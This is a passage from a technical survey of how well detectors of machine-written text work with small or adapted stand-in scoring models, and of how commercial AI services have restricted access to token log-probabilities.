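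The best stand-in was one of the smallest models, Meta's OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters. On average, its AUROC was only 0.07 lower than the one each generator achieved on its own text. OPT-6.7B, which is more than 50 times larger and from the same family, did much worse:

| Generator | OPT-125M scores | OPT-6.7B scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT | 0.81 | 0.58 |

GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, managed only 0.45 on ChatGPT.

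Stand-in models detected text slightly better when they shared a model family or training data with the generator. On text from OPT-6.7B, scoring with OPT-6.7B itself gave an AUROC of 0.91, and scoring with smaller OPT models gave between 0.87 and 0.89. The smallest GPT-Neo gave 0.86, and a GPT-2 model of about the same size gave 0.84. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 did worst because it was trained on a different collection of web pages.

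Training time had a similar effect to size. EleutherAI has published copies of its Pythia models from different stages of training. For every Pythia model tested, the finished version was the worst stand-in and a partly trained one was the best. Copies of Pythia-160M saved between steps 5,000 and 50,000, out of 143,000, came within 0.05 of the generators' own results.

Mireshghallah and colleagues explain the advantage of small models with two observations. First, a larger model predicts human text better, so it gives human text higher scores, which narrows the gap with machine text. Second, a model tends to give high scores to text from generators its own size or larger, and lower scores to text from smaller ones. A very small stand-in therefore gives high scores to text from nearly every generator.

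The first observation fits the results for GPT-3 better than the second, which can't explain them. GPT-3 is far larger than either stand-in, so if a model gives high scores to text from any larger generator, OPT-6.7B should have done about as well on GPT-3 as OPT-125M did. The first observation also agrees with the results for partly trained models, which predict human text less well than finished ones, and with the theory of mismatch, in which a stand-in loses detection power as it gets closer to human writing.

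The researchers compared existing models rather than changing one property at a time, so neither observation establishes a cause. Most of their generators were small open models, and they tested only DetectGPT's procedure. They say that other kinds of models would need further experiments.

Later results suggest that a stand-in's accuracy doesn't depend on size alone. In their 2024 Glimpse paper, Bao and colleagues compared open stand-ins on text from commercial models. The old pair of GPT-J and GPT-Neo had an average AUROC of 0.91. The newer models did worse, with 0.79 for Llama-3-8B, 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.68 for Microsoft's Phi-2, which is about the same size as GPT-Neo. The newer models were trained on much more text, so the finding fits the results for partly trained models. Some of the old pair's advantage may also come from using two models instead of one.

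Older stand-ins aren't always more accurate, however. Tang and colleagues ran a one-model version of Fast-DetectGPT on GEN with five stand-ins. Llama-3.1-8B, the newest, had the highest AUROC at 0.46, while GPT-Neo had 0.26. Falcon-7B had 0.43, but its instruction-trained version had only 0.21. All five did worse than random guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5. With a different test, NTS, GPT-Neo was the best of the five at 0.76. The best stand-in depends on the test and the texts, and some large commercial models are better scorers than any of these open ones.

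### Edited text and other languages

Many people use a model to improve their own writing or ask a second model to reword the first one's output. Both make detection with a stand-in harder. In MIRAGE, Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo had an AUROC of 0.57 on human texts that generators had only polished and 0.55 on human texts they had paraphrased. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected 12% of the polished texts and 10% of the paraphrased ones. Whether such texts should count as machine-written is debatable, since a person supplied the content.

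The HART collection contains machine drafts that someone or something has reworked to sound more human. How well a test copes depends on who did the reworking. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, Fast-DetectGPT had these results:

| Who reworked the machine draft | AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.92 | 80% |
| Another language model | 0.61 | 39% |
| A tool made for the purpose | 0.50 | 21% |

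The first row is based on only about 100 machine drafts, but the difference is large. It is also surprising, since one might expect human editing to disguise a machine's text the most. People may have left more of the original wording in place.

Different kinds of machine editing also have opposite effects on accuracy. On DetectRL-X, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.69 for the original machine texts. It rose to 0.88 after a model expanded them, but fell to 0.43 after a model condensed them and to 0.41 after a model polished them. At a false positive rate of 5%, Binoculars caught 9% of the original texts but only 0.02% of the condensed ones.

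A stand-in also has to model the language well. With the Falcon pair and the same generators in every language, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.84 for French but 0.61 for Chinese, 0.45 for Russian and 0.36 for Arabic. Plain log-probability did better than Binoculars in all eight languages except English and French.

### A newer test for stand-ins

A stand-in's probabilities can be useful even where the older tests fail. In the experiment with five scoring models, a classifier trained on labelled texts used the same kind of token probabilities as Fast-DetectGPT. Its AUROC was at least 0.97 for both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Fast-DetectGPT never got above 0.68 for either. The probabilities evidently contain information about authorship that Fast-DetectGPT's formula doesn't use. A trained classifier may not work as well on unfamiliar material, though.

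Tang and colleagues propose a zero-shot test called *Context Perturbation Discrepancy* (CPD), which measures how much the earlier text helps the stand-in model predict each token. The stand-in scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the token immediately before it.

In "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree", GPT-2 gives "tree" a probability of 76%. After the single word "the", almost any noun could follow, so suppose that "tree" has a probability of 0.1%. The rest of the proverb then raises its log-probability by about 6.6. CPD compares this gain with the average gain over all the tokens that could have come next:

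$$\delta_j = \log\frac{p(x_j \mid x_{<j})}{p(x_j \mid x_{j-1})} - \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<j})\,\log\frac{p(v \mid x_{<j})}{p(v \mid x_{j-1})}$$

The first term is the gain for the actual token. The second is the expected gain under the stand-in model, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's two predictions. CPD adds up the differences between the two terms over the text and divides the sum by their expected standard deviation. A high score suggests that a machine wrote the text.

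CPD's formula can also be rearranged as one quantity minus another. The first is the numerator of one-model Fast-DetectGPT, which is the log-probability minus its expected value. The second is the same kind of quantity calculated from the short context. On DetectRL-X, each quantity alone had an AUROC of about 0.72, but the combination reached 0.92. Some of the variation between texts affects both quantities equally, so the subtraction cancels it.

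With Falcon-7B as the only stand-in, CPD did better than the older tests on all three collections:

| Collection | CPD | Best of the other zero-shot tests |
|---|---|---|
| HART | 0.98 (93%) | 0.94 (86%) |
| DetectRL-X | 0.92 (66%) | 0.73 (25%) |
| GEN | 0.94 (80%) | 0.69 (43%) |

The percentages are again the shares of machine-written texts caught at a false positive rate of 5%. The test with the best AUROC doesn't always catch the largest share.

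CPD needs the stand-in's full next-token distribution twice for every position, which an open model can provide. CPD takes less time and memory than Fast-DetectGPT does with two models.

CPD's accuracy still depends on the choice of stand-in. On GEN, replacing Falcon-7B with its instruction-trained version lowered the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.80, mainly because human texts then scored higher. CPD also misses more texts from some generators than from others. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 37% of the texts from GPT-OSS-20B and 86% of those from GPT-OSS-120B. Deleting characters from the machine texts in DetectRL-X lowered the share it caught there from 66% to 21%.

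DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT also had excellent results in the papers that introduced them, but did worse when other researchers tried them on new generators. CPD's results date from November 2026, so other researchers have not yet tested it this way.

A tester also has to set the threshold before seeing the texts. Tang and colleagues used a separate set of texts from GEN to choose a threshold that should have given a false positive rate of 5%. On DetectRL-X, the same threshold wrongly flagged 7% of the human texts in English and 12% of those in Spanish.

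## Which probabilities do commercial model services reveal?

A tester who can get the generator's own probabilities doesn't need a stand-in model. In early 2023, this was possible even for some of the largest commercial models, because OpenAI and AI21 Labs let paying customers get a model's probabilities for any text. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google document no way to do this with their current models. OpenAI's newest models don't even provide log-probabilities for the text they generate, and Anthropic's apparently don't either.

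### How scoring access narrowed

OpenAI first sold GPT-3 through its Completions API, which takes a piece of text and continues it. Customers could use the API's `echo` and `logprobs` settings to get the log probability of each token in text they supplied, as DetectGPT did.

OpenAI's reference page for this service, *Create completion*, still describes both settings in November 2026. The service returns up to five alternatives at each position, plus the actual token if it isn't among them. The page mentions log-probabilities only for output tokens, although DetectGPT's code also relied on them for echoed tokens.

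Scoring text with davinci, the largest of the original GPT-3 models, was affordable. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, gives davinci's price as $20 per million tokens, so the 900,000 tokens needed to check 30 short essays with DetectGPT would have cost about $18.

ChatGPT launched in November 2022 as a website that returned only text. When OpenAI opened an API for the model behind it in March 2023, the API did not return log-probabilities. In July 2023, OpenAI labelled the Completions API "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new public models on it. It shut down the original GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024.

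OpenAI replaced them with three models: gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002. According to users, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct stopped returning log-probabilities for echoed text in October 2023. That left babbage-002 and davinci-002, base models that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions. In December 2023 OpenAI added log-probabilities to its chat API, but only for tokens that the model generates.

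The two base models were due to close on 28 September 2026 and are almost certainly gone. By 18 November, OpenAI had dropped them from its list of upcoming closures. This doesn't confirm that they closed, but the list includes no models due to close before 1 December.

However, the reference page for the Completions API still named both models in November. This is weak evidence that they still work, because in October 2026 the equivalent page for the chat API, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, still named a version of GPT-4 that was due to close in June 2025. OpenAI tells customers that they may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its public shutdown, so a few organisations could still have access.

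Even before these models closed, they were of limited use for scoring text with its own generator. OpenAI rates the intelligence of *davinci-002* as "Low", and the model's training data ends in September 2021, so few students would have used it to write an essay. It was mainly useful to testers as a cheap stand-in for the actual generator, at $2 per million tokens. The closures also affect Glimpse, which depends on services that score supplied text.

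### What the services provide in late 2026

OpenAI's chat API can return the log-probability of each generated token and of up to 20 alternatives. Whether a model supports this depends mostly on how it handles *reasoning*, the text that many recent models generate before they answer. Developers set the amount of reasoning with a setting called reasoning effort, and on some models they can turn it off by choosing "none".

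According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 support log-probabilities only when reasoning effort is "none", which is the default for GPT-5.2. Requests for log-probabilities from the older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano produce an error.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* keeps the same condition, but two of the models it covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, have no "none" setting, so they can't provide log-probabilities. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna still can, as can the older GPT-6 Sol. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out on 17 November 2026, OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6.2* to leave out the log-probability settings.

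Developers don't always get the probabilities the documentation describes. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one user tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but asking for two or more alternatives caused a server error on every model except GPT-5.1, which returned up to five. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini.

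Anthropic lets developers use its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the two log-probability settings as "Ignored" and the corresponding part of the response as "Always empty". A program that asks for log-probabilities therefore gets a normal answer without them and without an error message. For several other missing features, such as prompt caching, Anthropic refers developers to its own API, but it doesn't do so for log-probabilities, which suggests that its own API doesn't provide them either.

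In Google's Gemini API, the `responseLogprobs` setting turns on log-probabilities for the generated tokens, and `logprobs` sets the number of alternative tokens. Google's guide to these settings dates from 2025, so the rules may differ for Google's newest models.

| Models | Log-probabilities for supplied text | Log-probabilities for generated text | Alternatives per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | No | No | None |
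| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | No | Only with reasoning off | Up to 20 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | No | Only with reasoning off | Up to 20 officially, fewer in users' tests |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o (closes 14 January 2027) | No | Yes | Up to 20 |
| OpenAI: babbage-002, davinci-002 (almost certainly closed) | Yes, according to users | Yes | Up to 5 |
| Anthropic: Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible API | No | No | None |
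| Google: Gemini (2025 guide) | No | Yes | Up to 20 |
| Open-weight models on the tester's own hardware | Yes | Yes | The whole vocabulary |

### Why log-probabilities for generated text can't score an essay

A service that returns log-probabilities only for its model's reply gives none for the essay itself. A tester could try to recover them one token at a time. They would submit the first 50 tokens of the essay, ask the model to continue with a single token, and look for the essay's 51st token among the 20 alternatives, which are listed with their log-probabilities. They would then repeat this with the first 51 tokens, and so on.

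A 200-token passage would take about 200 requests. DetectGPT with 100 rewrites would take about 20,000 more, because each rewrite also needs about 200. Those 20,000 requests would contain about two million input tokens. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a price of $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, which can return log-probabilities. The total would be about 20 cents per passage, plus a little for the instructions and the generated tokens, so money is not the main obstacle.

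The larger problem is that the tester would get no value for any token outside the top 20. Rare words such as "apple" in the proverb would usually be missing, and they contribute heavily to a passage's total. A few missing values can therefore change the total by more than the difference DetectGPT measures.

A chat model also tends to answer a text instead of continuing it. Given half an essay about libraries, it may begin its reply with "Here" or "This", and the probabilities are then for the first words of an answer. The tester can instruct it to continue the essay, but the instruction changes the probabilities.

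Reasoning adds another mismatch. If a model writes hidden reasoning $r$ before it answers a prompt $c$, the probability of an essay $x$ is

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_r p(r \mid c)\, p(x \mid c, r)$$

The sum covers every piece of reasoning the model might have written, so nobody can compute it exactly. Even OpenAI could only estimate it by generating many samples of reasoning. If the student used a model with reasoning on, log-probabilities from the same model with reasoning off come from a different distribution.

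The model may also have changed since the student used it. OpenAI updated `chat-latest`, its model for developers that follows the one in ChatGPT, four times between June and November 2026. A teacher who checks an October essay in December may be scoring it with a successor of the model that wrote it. Once a company retires a closed model, outsiders can no longer query it. They will generally be unable to query GPT-4o from 14 January 2027.

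### Why companies might withhold probabilities

In 2023 OpenAI said it was retiring its old completion models because it was investing more in its chat API and wanted to make better use of its computing capacity. That doesn't explain why the chat API never offered scores for supplied text, and OpenAI's guides to reasoning models give no reason for restricting log-probabilities. Any explanation of these restrictions has to be inferred.

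**Protecting the model's design.** Two papers from March 2024 showed that log-probabilities can reveal secret details of a closed model. Both rely on the fact that a language model's final calculation produces scores for many tokens from far fewer internal numbers. The smallest GPT-2, for example, computes scores for 50,257 tokens from only 768 internal numbers. The scores therefore can't vary independently, and someone who collects enough of them can work out how many internal numbers there are.

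*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the hidden dimension of several OpenAI models, which is the number of internal values the final layer uses to score each possible next token. For two small models, ada and babbage, it also recovered all the final layer's parameters, up to a mathematical transformation that doesn't affect the model's output, for less than $20. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension was about 4,096.

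The final layer is a small part of a model, and neither team could reconstruct the rest. Still, after Carlini and colleagues warned them privately, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. This is the clearest evidence that security concerns have affected access to log-probabilities. The attacks can't easily explain the loss of echoed log-probabilities in October 2023, five months before either paper appeared.

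**Preventing copies.** Log-probabilities also help someone train a new model to imitate an existing one (*distillation*). The new model can learn from the proverb's text alone that "tree" is a good ending. With the probabilities, it can also learn that "trees" and "apple" were possible but much less likely, so it learns more from each example. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict access to their models' reasoning. OpenAI gives developers some of it only in encrypted form, and Anthropic returns summaries. These restrictions would fit a general policy of making models harder to copy, but they don't prove that one exists.

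Concern about copying applies to log-probabilities for any text, including generated text, so it explains the rules for GPT-6.2 better than it explains why GPT-4o returns log-probabilities for its own output but not for a user's essay. Two other possible reasons apply specifically to text the user supplies.

A model often gives unusually high probabilities to text that it saw in training, so anyone who can score a text of their choice can look for signs that a particular book or article was in the training data. Some researchers use the same token probabilities both for this and to detect machine-written text. A company facing copyright claims might prefer to withhold these probabilities to avoid revealing what its model was trained on.

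Withholding the log-probabilities of a prompt's tokens saves some computation. Scoring a prompt requires a next-token distribution after every token, whereas starting a reply requires one only after the prompt's last token. Scoring also interferes with prompt caching, where a service stores its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them. The stored calculations don't normally include the prompt's log-probabilities, so the service would have to redo some of the work. The extra computation is modest, and OpenAI performed it for years when it served GPT-3, so saving it is probably not the main reason services withhold these log-probabilities.

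Some users suspect that OpenAI specifically wants to stop outsiders from measuring the perplexity of text, which would make detection a target of the restrictions. No public evidence supports this. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another discussion on the developer forum, a user alleges that OpenAI alters the log-probabilities it does return to hide information about the model. The user offers no proof, but testers outside the company can't rule it out because they can't compare the returned values with the real ones.

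### Scoring with large open-weight models

None of these restrictions apply to an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes its parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can run it and get the full next-token distribution for any text, though some of these models are very large. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, and The Next Web reported that it has a trillion parameters. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, became public on 4 November 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

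The main difficulty is memory. The table shows roughly what a trillion parameters require, depending on how many bits the tester uses to store each one. The figures are for data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory and leave out the working memory the model also needs.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the parameters | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 |
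| 4 | 500 GB | 7 |

GPT-Neo, which many detection experiments use as a stand-in for the generator, needs about 5 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter and fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Storing a model's parameters with fewer bits saves memory, but a heavily compressed copy of the generator gives slightly different probabilities from the original.

Once the model is in memory, scoring is quick. Processing one token takes about two calculations per parameter, or two trillion in this case, so a 200-token passage takes about 400 trillion, which a modern data-centre chip can do in roughly a second. A server with eight such chips could run Fast-DetectGPT on the passage in about an eighth of a second and DetectGPT, which needs 101 scorings, in about 13 seconds. Checking one passage from each student in a class of 30 with DetectGPT would take a little over six minutes and cost about $2.50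 if each chip rents for $3 an hour.

These are rough figures for a model that uses all its parameters for every token. Most very large models use only a fraction of them at a time, so they would need less computation but just as much memory. The tester would also pay for the time spent downloading and loading at least 500 GB of parameters, which could easily cost more than the scoring. For a single teacher, setting up such a server is a bigger obstacle than the price, but a university could set one up once and share it.

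A tester can also keep a copy of an open-weight model indefinitely. Someone who saves the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro today can still score an essay with that exact version in ten years, whereas a closed model becomes unavailable when its owner retires it. The tester still has to guess the student's prompt and settings, and any instructions that the student's chat service added.

Running a trillion-parameter model is most worth the expense when the tester suspects that particular model of writing the text. If the generator is closed or unknown, the large model is only a stand-in for it, and Mireshghallah and colleagues found in their experiments that much smaller models were often better stand-ins.

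## Can the missing probabilities be estimated or replaced?

A tester who can't get a closed generator's full probabilities can estimate the missing ones, adapt an open model to predict text more like the generator does, or use a test that needs only generated text. Each approach has produced AUROCs above 0.95 on text from closed models. Most of these methods still need data from a closed model, such as partial probabilities or a few thousand samples of its writing.

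### Filling in a partial distribution

Fast-DetectGPT compares each token with all its alternatives, so it needs the full next-token distribution. Glimpse lets it work with a service that returns only the probabilities of the actual token and the few most likely tokens. Glimpse keeps those values and estimates the rest of the distribution.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the tester knows the total probability of the tokens missing from the list. A lower-ranked token also can't be more likely than a higher-ranked one, so the tester only has to estimate how the missing probabilities decline with rank.

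In the simplest version, each token beyond the list has a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the probability of the token above it. If the service returns the top $K$ probabilities and $p_{\text{rest}}$ is what remains,

$$p(k) = p_K\,\lambda^{k-K} \quad \text{for } k > K, \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{p_{\text{rest}}}{p_K + p_{\text{rest}}}$$

After the word "President", for example, the three likeliest tokens have probabilities of 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11. That leaves 0.28, so $\lambda$ is 0.28/0.39, or about 0.72:

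| Rank | Probability | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | Service |
| 2 | 0.24 | Service |
| 3 | 0.11 | Service |
| 4 | 0.079 | Estimate |
| 5 | 0.057 | Estimate |
| 6 | 0.041 | Estimate |
| 7 and below | 0.10 in total | Estimate |

The entropy of this distribution is 1.90 nats, and the three known tokens contribute only 0.95 of it.

Rank tests can use the same table. If the passage's next token has probability 0.05, the closest entry is at rank 5, so the tester treats the token as the fifth most likely.

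Bao and colleagues also tried two other shapes. One follows Zipf's law, which describes how often words occur in a language. It falls steeply at first and then very slowly. In the "President" example, it gives the fourth token about 0.04 instead of 0.08, but it gives the fiftieth about 0.001, while the geometric curve gives it almost zero. The other shape comes from a small neural network that learned from GPT-Neo's full distributions how the top probabilities relate to the rest.

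Detection benefits from an estimated tail, but the tail's exact shape hardly matters. When Bao and colleagues replaced the tail with zeros, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC with GPT-3.5 as the scoring model fell from 0.963 to 0.931. The three curves gave averages within 0.01 of one another. The geometric curve was the least accurate when compared with GPT-Neo's real distributions, yet it worked at least as well as the others for detecting machine text, probably because an error in the tail shifts the scores of human and machine text by similar amounts.

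### Results with closed scoring models

Bao and colleagues tested news, stories and biomedical answers from five closed generators, and pooled the three kinds of text. The table compares Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC with the open pair of GPT-Neo and GPT-J, and with two closed models whose distributions Glimpse completed:

| Generator | Open pair scores | GPT-3.5 scores | GPT-4 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
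| ChatGPT | 0.949 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4 | 0.900 | 0.941 | 0.965 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.926 | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.982 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.807 | 0.924 | 0.895 |
| Average | 0.906 | 0.954 | 0.955 |

Scoring with GPT-3.5 instead of the two open models halves the share of pairs of human and machine texts that the test ranks in the wrong order. The paper concludes that the latest models can detect their own output, but most of its table covers text from other models, such as Claude and Gemini, for which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were stand-ins. The largest improvement was on Gemini's text, and GPT-4 was better at separating Claude 3 Opus's text from human writing than at separating GPT-4's. It is also uncertain whether GPT-4's text was scored by the same version that wrote it, because the scoring model was a version from November 2023 and the paper identifies the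 generator only as "gpt-4". The closed models were evidently better scorers than GPT-Neo, whether or not they had written the text.

Wong and colleagues also got such results with open scoring models. They ran Binoculars, with its usual pair of open Falcon models, on text from the same five generators, and its AUROCs averaged 0.972. Binoculars has done far worse on other collections, so these texts may be easy for it. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that only a closed model can detect closed models' text.

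Glimpse requires one request per passage, but it still needs log-probabilities for text the user supplies, which commercial services have largely stopped offering. For this reason, Wong and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 out of their Glimpse experiments. They used davinci-002 instead, which averaged 0.930 over eight generators.

### Do larger models make better scoring models?

Mireshghallah and colleagues found that small models were usually the best stand-ins for DetectGPT. Bao and colleagues found the opposite for Fast-DetectGPT with OpenAI's models, where the average AUROC rose from 0.919 with babbage-002 to 0.937 with davinci-002, 0.954 with GPT-3.5 and 0.955 with GPT-4.

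Both findings can be right, because they concern different tests and different models. Fast-DetectGPT compares each token's log-probability with the average log-probability of tokens sampled from the model's predictions at that position, so it may lose less accuracy when a larger model predicts human text better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also chat models, like the generators in the experiment, while Mireshghallah and colleagues used mostly base models as stand-ins.

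The evidence that size itself helps is weak. Bao and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters, the size of the original GPT-3, but OpenAI has not published the model's size. Finlayson and colleagues estimated a hidden dimension of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is typical of models with about 7 billion parameters. In the same experiments, open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did worse than the much smaller GPT-Neo. The cleanest comparison is between babbage-002 and davinci-002, because both are base models from one company, and the gain there was 0.018.

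Bao and colleagues also report that babbage-002 caught the most machine text at false positive rates below 0.1%. Their pooled data contained only 450 human texts, so a rate below 0.1% allows no false positives, and the result depends on the single most machine-like human text.

### Fine-tuning a stand-in on the generator's text

A closed model's text contains information about its probabilities, because the model produces likely words more often than unlikely ones. *DALD* uses this information to make an open stand-in more like the generator. It trains the stand-in to predict the closed model's answers to about 5,000 prompts. The training uses low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Fast-DetectGPT or another test then uses the adapted model as usual.

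The training samples for GPT-4 and ChatGPT came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, so the researchers did not have to query either model. For Claude 3, they collected samples by sending it prompts from WildChat.

*DALD* reports these AUROCs on GPT-4's text. The ordinary tests used their usual stand-ins or an unadapted Llama 2, and the adapted stand-in was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

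| Test | Biomedical answers | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, adapted stand-in | 0.98 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| DetectGPT | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| DetectGPT, adapted stand-in | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

DetectGPT improved on all three kinds of text but still performed well below Fast-DetectGPT. About 2,000 samples were enough for the full benefit, and 500 to 1,000 matched the unadapted baseline. For German news, 1,000 German samples from GPT-4 raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.996.

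The method did less well when another team tested it. Wong and colleagues ran the published version of the adapted Llama 2 on text from eight closed generators. Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.923 with it, compared with 0.893 for the ordinary open pair. The two were equal on GPT-4's text, at 0.90, and the adapted model was worse on GPT-4 Turbo's, at 0.81 against 0.85. Some of the difference from the original results probably comes from pooling, since it is harder to separate human from machine text when news, stories and technical answers are ranked together.

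### Looking up what the generator wrote in similar places

kNNProxy, which Wong and colleagues published in April 2026, also learns from samples, but it doesn't train anything. It builds a large index of places in the closed model's text. Each entry contains a context and the token that followed it. The stand-in converts every context into a list of numbers, so that the program can find contexts that resemble a new one.

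To score a passage, kNNProxy looks up the most similar contexts at each position and counts which tokens came next, giving closer contexts more weight. It then mixes the result with the stand-in's own prediction:

$$\hat{p}(v) = w\,p_{\text{stand-in}}(v) + (1-w)\,p_{\text{retrieved}}(v)$$

Suppose the stand-in gives a word a probability of 20%, and the generator used that word in 60% of the similar contexts. With $w$ at one half, the new probability is 40%, and the log-probability rises from −1.6 to −0.9. If the generator never used the word in those contexts, the probability falls to 10% and the log-probability to −2.3. Human text contains more words that the generator never used in similar contexts, so its log-probability should fall more.

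One of the paper's examples shows this with a human and a GPT-4 answer to a question about health care in Kenya, scored by Falcon-7B as the stand-in. Before retrieval, the human answer was slightly more predictable, with an average log-probability of −2.66 against −2.71 for the GPT-4 answer. After retrieval, both were less predictable, but the human answer's average fell further, to −3.35 against −2.99, so the GPT-4 answer correctly ranked as the more predictable one.

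Wong and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the retrieved distribution can be from the generator's:

$$\lVert p_{\text{generator}} - p_{\text{retrieved}} \rVert_1 \le L\,r + V\sqrt{\frac{\log(2V/\delta)}{2k}}$$

The left side sums the differences over all tokens. On the right, $r$ is the average distance to the retrieved contexts, $L$ is how quickly the generator's predictions change with distance, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $k$ is the effective number of retrieved contexts. The limit holds with probability $1-\delta$. Retrieving more contexts reduces random error but brings in less similar ones, and the formula includes both effects. However, the limit is too loose to be useful. With 50,000 tokens, 1,024 contexts and 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 4,200, but two distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure.

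With an index of GPT-4's answers from WildChat, the method raised the average AUROC over the eight closed generators from 0.893 to 0.954 for Fast-DetectGPT and from 0.974 to 0.990 for Binoculars. Scoring ran on a single graphics card and needed no requests to a closed model.

Part of the gain comes from keeping very unlikely tokens from dominating the average, which Wong and colleagues do by raising any log-probability below −7.5 to −7.5. In one experiment, this step alone increased the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.943. It uses no information about the generator, so a tester could apply it to any stand-in. Retrieval had a larger effect, raising the AUROC from 0.81 to about 0.91.

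### Comparing patterns of surprise

A third approach leaves the stand-in's probabilities unchanged and learns what they normally look like for human and machine text. Chen and Khisti's detector, SurpMark, does this by counting how a text moves between levels of surprise. The main experiments used GPT-2 Large as the stand-in and, for each kind of writing, 300 human and 300 machine texts as references.

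The number of levels has to stay small. With six levels there are 36 possible moves from one token to the next, and a 200-token passage contains only 199 moves from which to estimate how likely each one is. Six or seven levels generally gave the best results.

SurpMark did best where the usual tests had failed. These AUROCs are averages over news, stories and encyclopaedia text:

| Test | GPT-5-Chat | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
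|---|---|---|---|
| SurpMark, seven levels | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| DetectGPT | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Binoculars | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The average surprise of GPT-5-Chat's text is so close to that of human text that a test based on it does no better than guessing, but the order of surprising and predictable tokens still differs. SurpMark also had an advantage over the other tests in the table, because its machine references came from the same generator as the machine texts it had to detect. References alone are not enough, since the detector R-Detect uses them too and reached only 0.68 on GPT-5-Chat.

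The references don't have to be exactly the same kind of writing as the text being tested. On product and restaurant reviews from several generators, SurpMark's AUROC was 0.90 with reviews as references, 0.88 with stories and 0.85 with scientific abstracts, compared with 0.71 for Fast-DetectGPT. At a false positive rate of 5%, however, SurpMark caught only about two thirds of the machine-written reviews with each type of reference. Chen and Khisti warn against accusing anyone of plagiarism based on its result alone.

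Most of the work is preparation. Accuracy levels off at about 100 reference texts, which a tester can reuse for every passage, whereas DetectGPT has to create about 100 new rewrites for each passage.

### Are these methods still zero-shot?

None of the three sample-based methods is zero-shot in Mitchell and colleagues' sense, because all of them learn from example texts. DALD and kNNProxy learn only from machine text, so they learn how the generator writes but not how to separate its text from human text. SurpMark uses labelled examples of both, which makes it closer to a small trained classifier, though it leaves the language model unchanged.

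What these methods are called matters less than whether they, like trained detectors, often fail on unfamiliar text. Collecting samples normally requires knowing the generator, and *DALD* says the samples should come from exactly the same version of the model.

Its own results suggest otherwise, since a stand-in trained on GPT-4's text alone had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all three kinds of text from Claude 3, almost the same as after training on Claude's own text. Wong and colleagues even detected text from Claude 3 Sonnet better with an index of GPT-4 text (0.966) than with an index of Claude text (0.916). The indexes probably differed in size and quality, and the Claude samples may have come from an older model. Still, both results suggest that a stand-in mainly learns from adaptation how chat models write in general, and only secondarily how one particular model writes.

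If so, a tester may not need to know the generator, and an update may do little harm if the new version writes much like the old one. But some generators remain difficult. On DetectRL, a benchmark that includes paraphrased and deliberately altered text, Wong and colleagues built the index from one generator's text and tested it on others. They report *F1*, which combines the share of machine texts that a test catches with the share of texts it flags that are in fact machine-written. Binoculars averaged 0.91 with kNNProxy and 0.74 without it. On text from Claude Instant, an early Anthropic model, it scored 0.68 to 0.76 with the index and 0.30 to 0.40 without it.

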